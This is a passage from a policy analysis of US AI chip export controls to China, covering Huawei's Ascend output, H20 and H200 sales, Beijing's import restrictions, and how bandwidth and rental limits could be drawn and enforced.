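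Factory yield, the share of dies that work, is another source of uncertainty. The Institute for Progress cites estimates of 5 to 20 percent for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C, and each 910C needs two. A wafer therefore produces about two finished chips at a 5 percent yield and eight at 20 percent. At 20,000 wafers a month, annual output would be about 480,000 chips at the lower yield and 1.9 million at the higher.

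Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, would soon have enough capacity even at poor yields, and that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit production. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month after the US announced its memory controls in December 2024, before companies had to comply.

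On Chinese-made HBM, the forecasts for 2026 nearly agree. Patel and colleagues thought it would support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI puts it at 240,000. The rest of Epoch AI's 1.5 million comes from other kinds of memory:

- 430,000 older 910Cs use what remains of the foreign stockpile, plus HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 80,000 of the new 950DT chips use smuggled HBM.
- 750,000 of the new 950PR chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity.

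Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and rejected it as unsuitable for serving leading models at scale or for modern reinforcement learning. Huawei uses it more narrowly in the 950PR, a chip designed for prefill, where arithmetic matters more than memory speed.

ChinaTalk estimates that the AI chips Chinese companies have designed total about 900,000 H100-equivalents, with companies other than Huawei responsible for roughly a quarter. It estimates that Alibaba's chip division has sold about 470,000 AI chips and Baidu's about 200,000, but most are weak, and Alibaba's amount to only about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025 and was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

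### An Ascend beside an H20

The table gives the main specifications of Huawei's chips and the H20. The last column applies the earlier calculation to one user running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so the table uses Epoch AI's assumption.

| Chip | 8-bit operations a second | Memory bandwidth | Minimum time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
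| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | 4.0 TB/s | 17.5 ms |
| Huawei 910C | about 1,550 trillion | 3.2 TB/s | 21.9 ms |
| Huawei 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 1.6 TB/s | 43.8 ms |
| Huawei 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 4.0 TB/s | 17.5 ms |

On paper, the 910C is a little slower than the H20 at decode and about five times as fast at prefill. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the 950PR has 2.8 times the H20's performance, but adds that nobody can verify it because the comparison uses a 4-bit number format that the H20 does not support. The 950PR is much worse than the H20 at decode because its memory is slow.

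Direct tests of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips on the same task are hard to find, so the comparison is indirect. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance at inference. The Institute for Progress combined this with its claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100, which would make the H20 twice as fast as the 910C. But the 20 percent advantage applies to small batches. When serving DeepSeek's models to many users, an H20 did a third of an H100's work. At that rate, a 910C with 60 percent of an H100's performance would be nearly twice as fast as an H20.

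A newer result suggests that Huawei's 950DT is about as fast as the H20 at inference. Weijin Research's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that a 950DT system ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro model at 388 tokens a second with a delay of about 20 milliseconds. If that is the output of one chip and the delay is the time per token, the chip was handling about eight requests at once. In the August 2026 tests of V4-Pro on H20s with 141 gigabytes of memory, Ant's engineers got 418 tokens a second per chip, with each chip handling eight requests. The two tests may have used inputs of different lengths, and Huawei had not yet begun making the 950DT in volume. Still, the Institute's statement that the H20 is "far more powerful at inference" than any chip China could buy from a non-American company was too strong even when the H20 is compared with the 910C.

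### Foreign availability

Under US export regulations (15 CFR 768.2), a controlled item has foreign availability when the commerce secretary determines that the country in question can actually get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that Huawei's 910C did not meet the quantity requirement.

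How much capacity the sales would add depends on whether it is measured by arithmetic performance or memory bandwidth. In the table, the arithmetic figures for Huawei come from Epoch AI. The bandwidth figures for 2025 and 2026 are Epoch's chip counts multiplied by each chip's bandwidth. The older 910B counts as half a 910C because it has one die instead of two.

| Supply | Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | Memory bandwidth |
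|---|---|---|
| H20s on order in early 2025 | 200,000 | 5.3 million TB/s |
| Huawei's output, 2025 | 530,000 | 2.2 million TB/s |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 | 3.9 million TB/s |
| Huawei's output, 2028, using only Chinese-made HBM | about 1 million | 9.4 million TB/s |

Huawei could have matched the arithmetic speed of the H20s ordered with about 260,000 of its 910C chips, less than half the number it made in 2025. To match their bandwidth, it would have needed almost 1.7 million 910Cs, about twice the total number of Ascend chips it made that year. Huawei also had other customers, so it could not have sold its whole output to the three companies that ordered H20s.

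The Institute was therefore right about quantity for inference in 2025, and the H20 orders would still have exceeded Huawei's bandwidth output in 2026. If Epoch AI's forecast holds, by 2028 Huawei will produce nearly twice the bandwidth of those orders each year without foreign memory. A ban on the H20 could set back China's inference capacity by a few years, but probably not by a decade.

Even in its high case, the Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable ones. This difference in quantity is relevant because officials defended the H200 by pointing to CloudMatrix.

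### Whether H20s took chips from American buyers

Nvidia's chips draw on the same limited supply of TSMC wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to the Institute for Progress. The H20 uses wafers especially inefficiently because it is an H100-sized die with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. If Nvidia could have sold every H20 on order as an H100 instead, filling the H20 orders would have given China 200,000 H100-equivalents and deprived other buyers of 1.33 million.

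That is an upper limit, because it assumes that customers wanted 1.33 million more H100s when most were moving to Blackwell, and that every die was good enough for an H100. Chipmakers often sell partly defective dies as weaker products, and any H20s that Nvidia made this way would not have reduced the number of H100s available to American buyers.

Nvidia denied that the H20 had reduced its supply of other chips. In a statement after its August 2025 earnings call, quoted by TipRanks, it called the idea "categorically false" and said it could fill every order for H100s and H200s without delay. Tom's Hardware objected that Huang had just said on the call that both chips were sold out. The two statements are compatible if Huang meant, as Nvidia explained, that cloud companies had rented out all the chips they had installed, since Nvidia could still have had more to sell. But outsiders cannot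 check Nvidia's production schedule, and the company had billions of dollars at stake.

Nvidia's write-off is some evidence of how much the H20 shared with other products. Reusing materials reduced the charge by $1 billion, a little under a fifth of what Nvidia had set aside for the H20. Much of the rest was presumably finished chips or parts that fitted nothing else. Nvidia said on its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, in May 2025, that the H20 had no market outside China, though it later sold some of its stock elsewhere. This supports the distinction between existing chips, which displaced very little, and future production, which could displace a good deal.

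TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) concluded that new Chinese buyers would compete directly with existing customers. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. Memory prices jumped in early 2026.

How much displacement matters also depends on which chip Nvidia sells. In the Institute's scenarios for the B30A, the United States would get 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling. In its most cautious export scenario, that ratio falls to 4 if Nvidia can expand production to meet the extra demand, and to 3.3 if it cannot. Most of the reduction in the American lead therefore comes from the chips China receives. With the H20, the loss to other buyers could be the larger effect, because the chip provides so little computing power for the silicon it uses.

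### Signs of shortage in China

The clearest evidence of a shortage comes from DeepSeek. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek said when it released V4 in April 2026 that the model would have throughput problems until Huawei's 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* also reports that a lack of high-end hardware was limiting service for V4-Pro, the largest version. This evidence is fairly convincing because companies rarely announce a product by warning that they cannot serve everyone who wants it.

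Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was already serving R1 to users slowly to save computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, including in its paper on V3.2.

Chinese buyers behaved as if chips were scarce. After the H20 ban, Cambricon gained four large customers, and the average price of its main chip was 26 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI thinks part of this increase reflects the end of a discount for Cambricon's first big customer, probably ByteDance. Chinese buyers also got many chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than three times the arithmetic capacity of the H20 orders.

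DeepSeek's pricing suggests that it is not short of chips, since a company with a shortage would normally avoid attracting more customers. *The Nvidia Tax is Real*, a post on a Google developer forum, says that DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 percent in May 2026, to about $0.83 per million output tokens. The post credits Huawei's new systems for the lower price, but DeepSeek had said a month earlier that these would not arrive in quantity until later in the year. According to Fortune (2026), scarcity forced Chinese developers to build efficient models, which let them charge less. If so, DeepSeek could have cut its price despite a shortage.

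Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues found that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western chips, but DeepSeek's later V4 model worked on both Huawei's and Cambricon's hardware from the day of its release. Training has been harder to move to Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Domestic chips are therefore replacing American ones first in inference, the work the H20 does best.

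This evidence suggests that Chinese companies would have quickly put more H20s to use if they had been free to buy them. It does not prove that American controls alone caused the shortage, because Beijing was also keeping out H200s that Washington had approved.

### Estimates that would change the picture

How much H20 sales would add to China's supply depends most on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China can get. Patel and colleagues calculated that if HBM supply were not a constraint, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would have three times the combined bandwidth of the H20 orders, so the H20s would add comparatively little. A large leak of foreign HBM into China, or much faster progress by CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, would weaken the case for a ban more than any plausible change in Huawei's yields.

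The value of H20 sales to China also depends on how well Huawei's 950PR works in practice, since that chip makes up half of Huawei's expected output in 2026. If operators can use the 950PR only for prefill, they will need other chips for decode, and the H20 would suit that work very well. The H20 would then be worth more to China in 2026 than it was in 2025, even though Huawei is making more chips.

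Current evidence is consistent with one H20 providing as much capacity as two Ascend 910Cs or only half of one, depending on the workload. Testing both chips on the same models with the same number of users would settle the comparison.

The least certain figure is the amount of smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the smuggled chips have the H100's balance of arithmetic and memory, their total memory bandwidth is between 20% and 100% of that of the H20 orders. At the top of the range, smugglers would already have brought in as much inference capacity as the April letter was supposed to keep out.

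## Whether sales keep Chinese developers on American chips

Howard Lutnick, David Sacks and Jensen Huang were counting on H20 sales to keep Chinese developers on American technology and take business away from Huawei. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were short of chips in 2025 and 2026, so one would expect them to buy H20s eagerly once Washington allowed the sales again.

If supporters of the sales were right, Chinese companies that could choose between Nvidia and Huawei would buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, and their programmers would keep writing software for CUDA first. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers would then sell less than they otherwise would and have less money to spend on developing better chips. Purchases are fairly easy to check, but the effect on Huawei's investment is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what Huawei would have spent if Nvidia had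 sold more.

The argument also requires Beijing to let the companies choose. From the summer of 2025 it mostly didn't.

### Beijing's measures against the H20

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 licenses were coming, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia replied publicly that the H20 has no built-in vulnerabilities. It told investors that the Chinese government had raised the issue after American lawmakers proposed mandatory features for its chips, and that the publicity had discouraged customers.

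Officials also advised Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and customs officers began to check chip shipments more strictly. On September 15, China's antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which they approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. They considered that Nvidia had done so by selling Chinese customers degraded products, although American law barred it from selling those customers its better chips.

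Beijing could also exclude the H20 through technical standards. According to Nvidia, a Chinese government plan endorses standards for AI chips in new and renovated data centers, based on how much arithmetic a chip does per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. At 8-bit precision, the H20 does 74 operations for each byte it can read from memory, while Huawei's 910C does about 480. If the standards set a minimum number of operations per byte, the H20 would do very badly.

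Nvidia had thought it could sell at least $2 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if geopolitical problems eased, according to AlphaStreet's transcript, but it sold about $50 million. TrendForce reported that Colette Kress blamed geopolitics and growing competition for the lack of large orders. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 25, 2026, reports about $60 million in total H20 revenue under the licenses.

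At $12,000 each, the licensed Chinese purchases come to about 5,000 chips, or 0.4 percent of what Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had on order in April 2025. One customer outside the restrictions bought roughly $650 million of H20s in the quarter ending in July 2025, more than ten times as much as all the licensed Chinese buyers combined. Fortune reported that Huang had been describing China as a $50 billion opportunity.

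Nvidia said in its August 2026 filing that the Chinese government had restricted the sales, a simpler explanation than Kress had given. This is probably the main reason, since Chinese companies had ordered over a million H20s a few months earlier despite competition from Huawei.

### The H200 and the chips in Hong Kong

The H200 is a better test because it is much more powerful. If Beijing had rejected the H20 only for being weak, it should have welcomed the H200.

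Washington granted the first H200 license in February 2026. On an earnings call soon afterwards, Kress said that Nvidia had so far earned nothing from the chip in China and did not know "whether any imports will be allowed" (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*). In the following months Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200s and supplies it no longer expected to use. By mid-July more Chinese buyers had American licenses, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

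Beijing began to let some chips in that summer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarizes a report in The Information that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference.

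In August, Tencent and ByteDance each received about 10,000 H200s under case-by-case permits. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) says the companies could use these chips only in Hong Kong. Fadilpasic seems to confuse them with the other chips the US allowed the companies, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Sources told Reuters in November that China had let some H200s in.

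The estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong comes from two people familiar with the matter. Companies cannot easily use the chips there. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Hong Kong lacks the power to run the chips it has to hold. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

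The table shows how much Nvidia earned from H20s and H200s in China before and after the American restrictions. The figures come from Nvidia's filings and earnings calls.

| Period | Chip | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|
| Late January to early April 2025, before the license requirement | H20 | $4.6 billion |
| August 2025 to January 2026, under license | H20 | about $60 million |
| Quarter to July 26, 2026, under license | H200 and related chips | less than $0.9 billion |
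| Quarter to October 25, 2026, under license | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion |

The last row shows that Beijing did not shut Nvidia out completely. But it kept out 600,000 H200s, which have as much arithmetic capacity as 600,000 H100s. That is more than Epoch AI estimates for all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 and about two-thirds of its forecast for 2026. Beijing must place a high value on some other goal to give up that much computing power during a shortage.

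### What Chinese companies wanted

Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond when Reuters asked about the chips in Hong Kong. Companies that depend on Beijing's goodwill have little reason to complain publicly about its import policy, so their purchases are better evidence than their statements. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because it openly warned that hardware would limit its V4 service.

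In October 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported orders for more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards. These are workstation cards, less powerful than the H200, and Nvidia can sell them to China without a license. Chinese customers ordered more than six million in total, but Nvidia expected it could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. It told partners they might get 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* later put expected deliveries by early 2027 at about 1 percent, or tens of thousands of cards.

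The orders overstate demand, because a company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for a million. But even if every Chinese customer inflated its order tenfold, real demand would still be 600,000 cards, worth about $6.8 billion at the reported price of $11,400 each. This amount is more than a hundred times what Nvidia earned from licensed H20s.

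Prices for the H200 also suggest strong demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person's account in AsiaOne. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* found a firmer price in a university's procurement notice, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, though it did not confirm delivery.

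Nvidia reported $7.9 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong for the quarter that ended in July 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Less than $0.9 billion of it could have come from licensed data-center chips. Much of the rest probably came from gaming and workstation cards, which Nvidia could still sell freely. But some of these customers are server makers and distributors that resell Nvidia's products elsewhere, so the figure does not measure how much Nvidia hardware ended up in China.

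The American restrictions, which Huang blamed for the collapse of Nvidia's market share in China, explain only part of it. The April 2025 letter stopped H20 shipments, but after August 2025 Nvidia had licenses and still sold almost nothing, mainly because of Beijing. In neither case had Chinese companies decided that they preferred Huawei. Market share also counts only new sales, and Chinese companies still had nearly 1.5 million H20s.

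On demand, then, the people who favored selling were right about Chinese companies and wrong about the Chinese government.

### Software and Huawei's money

Chinese developers can evidently leave Nvidia's CUDA software when they have to, at least for running models. DeepSeek's V4 worked on Huawei's and Cambricon's chips from the day of its release, as Huang had feared. Fadilpasic reports that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) opened a one-gigawatt data center with clusters of 10,000 chips each and no Nvidia products.

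For training, however, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. An export lawyer consulted for the article thought the training might have happened in data centers abroad. The article does not describe the signs, so its claim about every leading model deserves some caution.

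If it is even roughly right, Chinese laboratories still depended on Nvidia for training while Nvidia could legally sell them almost nothing suitable. In that case, legal sales were not needed to keep them on CUDA, since smuggled and rented chips run the same software. Sales might still have strengthened the reliance on CUDA among smaller companies, which cannot easily rent a cluster in Malaysia or pay engineers to rewrite code for several kinds of chip.

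Huawei's limited supply weakens the prediction about its revenue. As long as Chinese buyers want more chips than Huawei can make, each chip Nvidia sells adds to China's total without taking a sale from Huawei.

Suppose Chinese companies want three million AI chips in a year and Chinese factories can make 1.5 million. If Nvidia sells one million, Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they make. Nvidia's market share rises from zero to 40 percent, but Huawei loses only to the extent that the extra supply lowers its prices. Domestic chips would go unsold only if Nvidia sold more than 1.5 million.

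After the H20 ban, Cambricon won new customers and its average price rose, as one would expect if American restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. But the years before the ban suggest that the effect on investment is limited, since neither Huawei nor the government behind it slowed down while the H20 was available. In 2024, Nvidia sold about a million H20s to China while Huawei was collecting millions of processor dies and memory stacks from abroad for its own chips.

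Nvidia argues the opposite in its August 2026 filing, saying that its exclusion from China helped competitors build larger communities of developers. This is plausible, since programmers learn the tools they use. But Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this argument, and it does not estimate how many developers have switched.

### Why Beijing refused

On one reading, selling chips to China was never going to create dependence, because the Chinese government had already decided to build its own industry. In *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, published by the European think tank ECIPE soon after the July 2025 reversal, Hao Wu called the sales a "calculated bait" aimed partly at Huawei, but expected them to have little effect on China's long-term course, which depended more on state investment than on foreign supply. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis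 News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

This reading fits well with Beijing's refusal of both the H20 and the much stronger H200, but it does not explain why Beijing tolerated Nvidia's near monopoly for so long, or why it started to admit H200s in August 2026. Chinese developers clearly can keep buying American chips and stay dependent on them for years, but Washington cannot count on Beijing to allow it.

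Anton Leicht favors a different explanation, that the April 2025 ban and its quick reversal convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. The timing supports this, since the summons came within weeks of the reversal. The security allegations fit too, because a buyer could not rely on a chip that the seller could disable after delivery.

Still, the ban can't have started the policy, because Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying H20s. The companies bought them anyway, so the ban may have turned weak advice into something closer to an order. Fear of another ban is also a poor explanation for leaving chips in a warehouse. Buyers who expect to lose access usually stock up, as Chinese companies did in 2022 and 2023, because chips that have been delivered keep working after a ban. And if Beijing had seriously believed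 that Nvidia's chips contained a remote switch, it would hardly have given tens of thousands of them to its largest internet companies.

The best explanation for what happened in 2026 is that Beijing was rationing imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, while Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's products. This explains the small allotments, the high unofficial prices, the rush for RTX cards and the reported distinction between training and inference. Inference is the work for which Chinese chips are closest to adequate, so reserving it for them guarantees customers for Huawei and Cambricon. Imports then go to training, where a shortage of good chips would hurt most.

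This explanation relies heavily on The Information's account of what officials told companies, since Beijing has not published an import policy for the H200. It also does not fully rule out the other two. Beijing may be protecting its chipmakers because it concluded from the April ban that it would need them.

If the account is accurate, Beijing wanted foreign chips only for training. The H20 was designed to be good at inference but poor at training, and American officials cited that weakness in defending it. The chip would therefore have had almost no place in China's plans, regardless of US export policy.

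### A seller's control when the buyer can refuse

Before an H200 can reach a data center in mainland China, Washington must approve its export and Beijing must approve its import. The number that arrives can't exceed the lower of the two governments' limits. If Beijing admits 200,000 chips, China gets at most 200,000, whether Washington approves 800,000 or two million.

Washington therefore sets the maximum that can be sold, and Beijing decides which of those chips to let in. Beijing will tend to admit chips where Chinese products are inadequate and refuse them where they would compete with Huawei. The sales that go through will then be those that help Chinese laboratories most and hurt Chinese chipmakers least, nearly the opposite of what Lutnick and Sacks intended.

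Scott Bessent described the H20 as leverage in trade talks, but that leverage is weaker because Beijing does not want Chinese companies to buy the chip. Permission to buy it still has some value, since Beijing could allow imports later if Huawei falls behind.

That option should also worry opponents of the sales. For most of the year after August 2025, Beijing's restrictions limited sales much as an American ban would have. Once Beijing relented a little, licensed sales rose from almost nothing to $2.4 billion within a few months, so the earlier low sales don't show that American permission was harmless. American chip controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the export that needed a license has already happened for the H200s there. Unless the licenses restrict where the chips may go next, Beijing could admit all 600,000 without further American approval, even though Nvidia has stopped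 shipping more.

A policy of selling chips to preserve China's dependence on them would need a way to discourage Beijing from refusing them, and the January 2026 rule has none. Long-term supply commitments could make Nvidia look more reliable, but Congress would probably object, and Beijing would have to believe that the next administration would honor them.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

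If Beijing admitted more H200s when Huawei missed its production targets and fewer when Huawei caught up, with American policy unchanged, that would be strong evidence of rationing. If it opened the market after a credible American promise not to cut off supplies, fear of another ban would look more important. If it kept refusing the chips despite Huawei's shortfalls and such a promise, and accepted slower progress as a result, the decision to build its own industry would be the better explanation.

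A published list of Beijing's import permit decisions would also help, because it could confirm The Information's report that Beijing admitted chips for training clusters and rejected them for chatbots.

Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, where Beijing's import rules don't apply, have mostly been able to choose their hardware, so developers' preferences have to be judged from what they rent there. The investment bank Jefferies expects America's new limits on such rentals to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-center revenue in the following year, according to Technopolis News. That suggests a very strong preference for Nvidia, though Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign data centers, and some of the lost revenue may come from users outside China.

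A fall in the premium that Chinese buyers pay for H200s on the unofficial market could be an early sign that they find Huawei's chips good enough. That would be the likely explanation if Beijing was still keeping most H200s out and rental capacity abroad had not grown.

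## Whether limits on inference chips can be drawn and enforced

Beijing can lift its import restrictions at any time, so a US government that wants to limit China's inference capacity needs its own limit. It has to choose a measurable property of a chip and set a threshold for it. It then has to deal with companies that design chips just below the threshold and with Chinese customers who rent restricted chips in other countries.

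### What each measure would catch

BIS has based its chip limits mainly on arithmetic speed since 2022. It would have to set the TPP limit below 2,368 to cover the H20, and Nvidia could respond by disabling more of the chip. At half its arithmetic speed, an H20 running the 70-billion-weight model would still generate 57 tokens a second for a single user, because the time it takes to read the weights limits its speed. Its maximum output for many users would fall from 2,114 tokens a second to about 1,057. A lower TPP limit would therefore reduce inference capacity only on chips serving many users at once.

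Memory bandwidth is a more direct measure. Nvidia described the April 2025 restriction only by comparison with the H20. Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a license if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 gigabytes a second, its input and output bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips and the rest of the computer) reached 1,100, or the two together reached 1,700. BIS set these limits by letters that bind only the companies that receive them, so a new chip designer could sell a similar product until BIS wrote to it too.

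The Institute for Progress proposed a simpler test that would cover any data-center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) had already defined that memory, and it controls stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. Nvidia could not escape this test by trimming a chip slightly. But the test would also catch Intel's Xeon Max, an ordinary server processor that uses HBM, and it would miss every AI chip with another kind of memory.

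Under the January 2026 rule, summarized in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Under the 2022 rule, by contrast, a chip escaped control if it fell below either of two thresholds. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which is even closer to the new ceiling than the H200's. Officials seem to have set the limits to fit products they were already willing to let companies sell.

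The table applies the four tests to the H20, the H200 and the RTX Pro 6000D, a card without HBM that Nvidia designed for China.

| Test | H20 | H200 | RTX Pro 6000D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368: no license | 15,832: license | presumably below 4,800: no license |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | 4,000: license | 4,800: license | 1,398: no license |
| Packaged with controlled HBM | yes: license | yes: license | no: no license |
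| Both January 2026 ceilings | below both | below both | below both |

The last row shows how BIS reviews license applications, and a chip below both ceilings may still need a license. Treated as a cutoff, those ceilings would block none of the three chips, but they would block Nvidia's B200, which has a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

Some inference chips would escape two of these tests because their memory is on the processor itself. Groq, an American company whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, built a chip with 230 megabytes of such memory, which it reads at 80 terabytes a second, twenty times the H20's rate. An operator would need about 300 of these chips to hold the 70-billion-weight model. The chip has no HBM, so a test for HBM would miss it, as would a bandwidth limit that counts only separate memory chips. But it performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations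 a second, and the resulting TPP of 6,000 exceeds the old arithmetic limit. BIS would cover the most chips by requiring a license for any that exceed either an arithmetic limit or a bandwidth limit.

### Cards built just under the bandwidth limit

Nvidia needed only a few months to design a chip that met the new limit. The RTX Pro 6000D, which it offered in China in 2025, reportedly has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the limit of 1,400. Nvidia also replaced its best gaming card for China, the RTX 5090D, with a version that has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes a second instead of 1,792. It probably did so for the same reason, which shows that a limit meant for data centers can also affect people who play video games.

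The 6000D is a poor but usable substitute for an H20. It would take 50 milliseconds to read 70 gigabytes of weights, so a single user would get about 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The card reportedly costs about $7,000, or $5,000 per terabyte a second of bandwidth, compared with $3,000 for an H20. Bigger models are harder to run because an operator has to split them among many cards, and 6000Ds exchange data at about 128 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for H20s.

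Chinese companies showed little interest in the card, and Beijing reportedly told them in September 2025 to stop ordering it. In 2026 they wanted the license-free RTX PRO 5500 instead. If Nvidia also kept the RTX PRO 5500 under the April 2025 limit, three million of them, roughly the number ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered, would have a combined bandwidth of up to 4.2 million terabytes a second. That is about four-fifths of the combined bandwidth of the H20s on order when the letter arrived.

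Limits on individual chips don't restrict how many can be sold. The January rule caps quantity at half of American sales, but only for chips that need a license. For the RTX PRO 5500, the actual constraint in late 2026 was Nvidia's production. The tens of thousands of cards expected to be delivered would provide about 1 percent as much total bandwidth as the H20 orders.

### Renting chips that never enter China

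Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting them abroad. Distance hardly matters for inference, because once the renter has sent a version of the model's weights abroad, only text has to cross the border. The H20 servers that Ant Group tested generated 5,700 tokens a second, or roughly 25 kilobytes, which is less than an ordinary video call uses. A signal takes about 13 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hong Kong, less time than an H20 needs to generate one token. Chinese laws on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

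Renting the chips remotely was also legal. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014. The regulations covered the export of a chip to Malaysia, but not its remote use by a customer in Shenzhen.

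Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one data center campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, holds chips equivalent to 584,000 H100s. That is nearly three times the arithmetic capacity of the H20s on order in early 2025. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, so the estimate does not show how much of this capacity Chinese companies use.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. Nvidia then tightened its terms, and its cloud partners faced a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business by early November, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

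### Chips owned by overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company could also set up a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore and have it buy the chips. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to prevent this by basing the license requirement on where a buyer's parent company is headquartered as well as on where the chips are going.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure which parts of the rule still applied, because some restated older BIS guidance. That uncertainty left room for subsidiaries to acquire Blackwell chips.

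BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 addressed those purchases. A company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is Chinese, needs a license for advanced chips wherever it takes delivery. Kessler advised companies without a license to report themselves, but did not require them to return the chips. By November BIS was describing the license requirement as settled law. A subsidiary abroad could still rent the same chips from a local cloud company without a license.

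### The remote-access rule of November 2026

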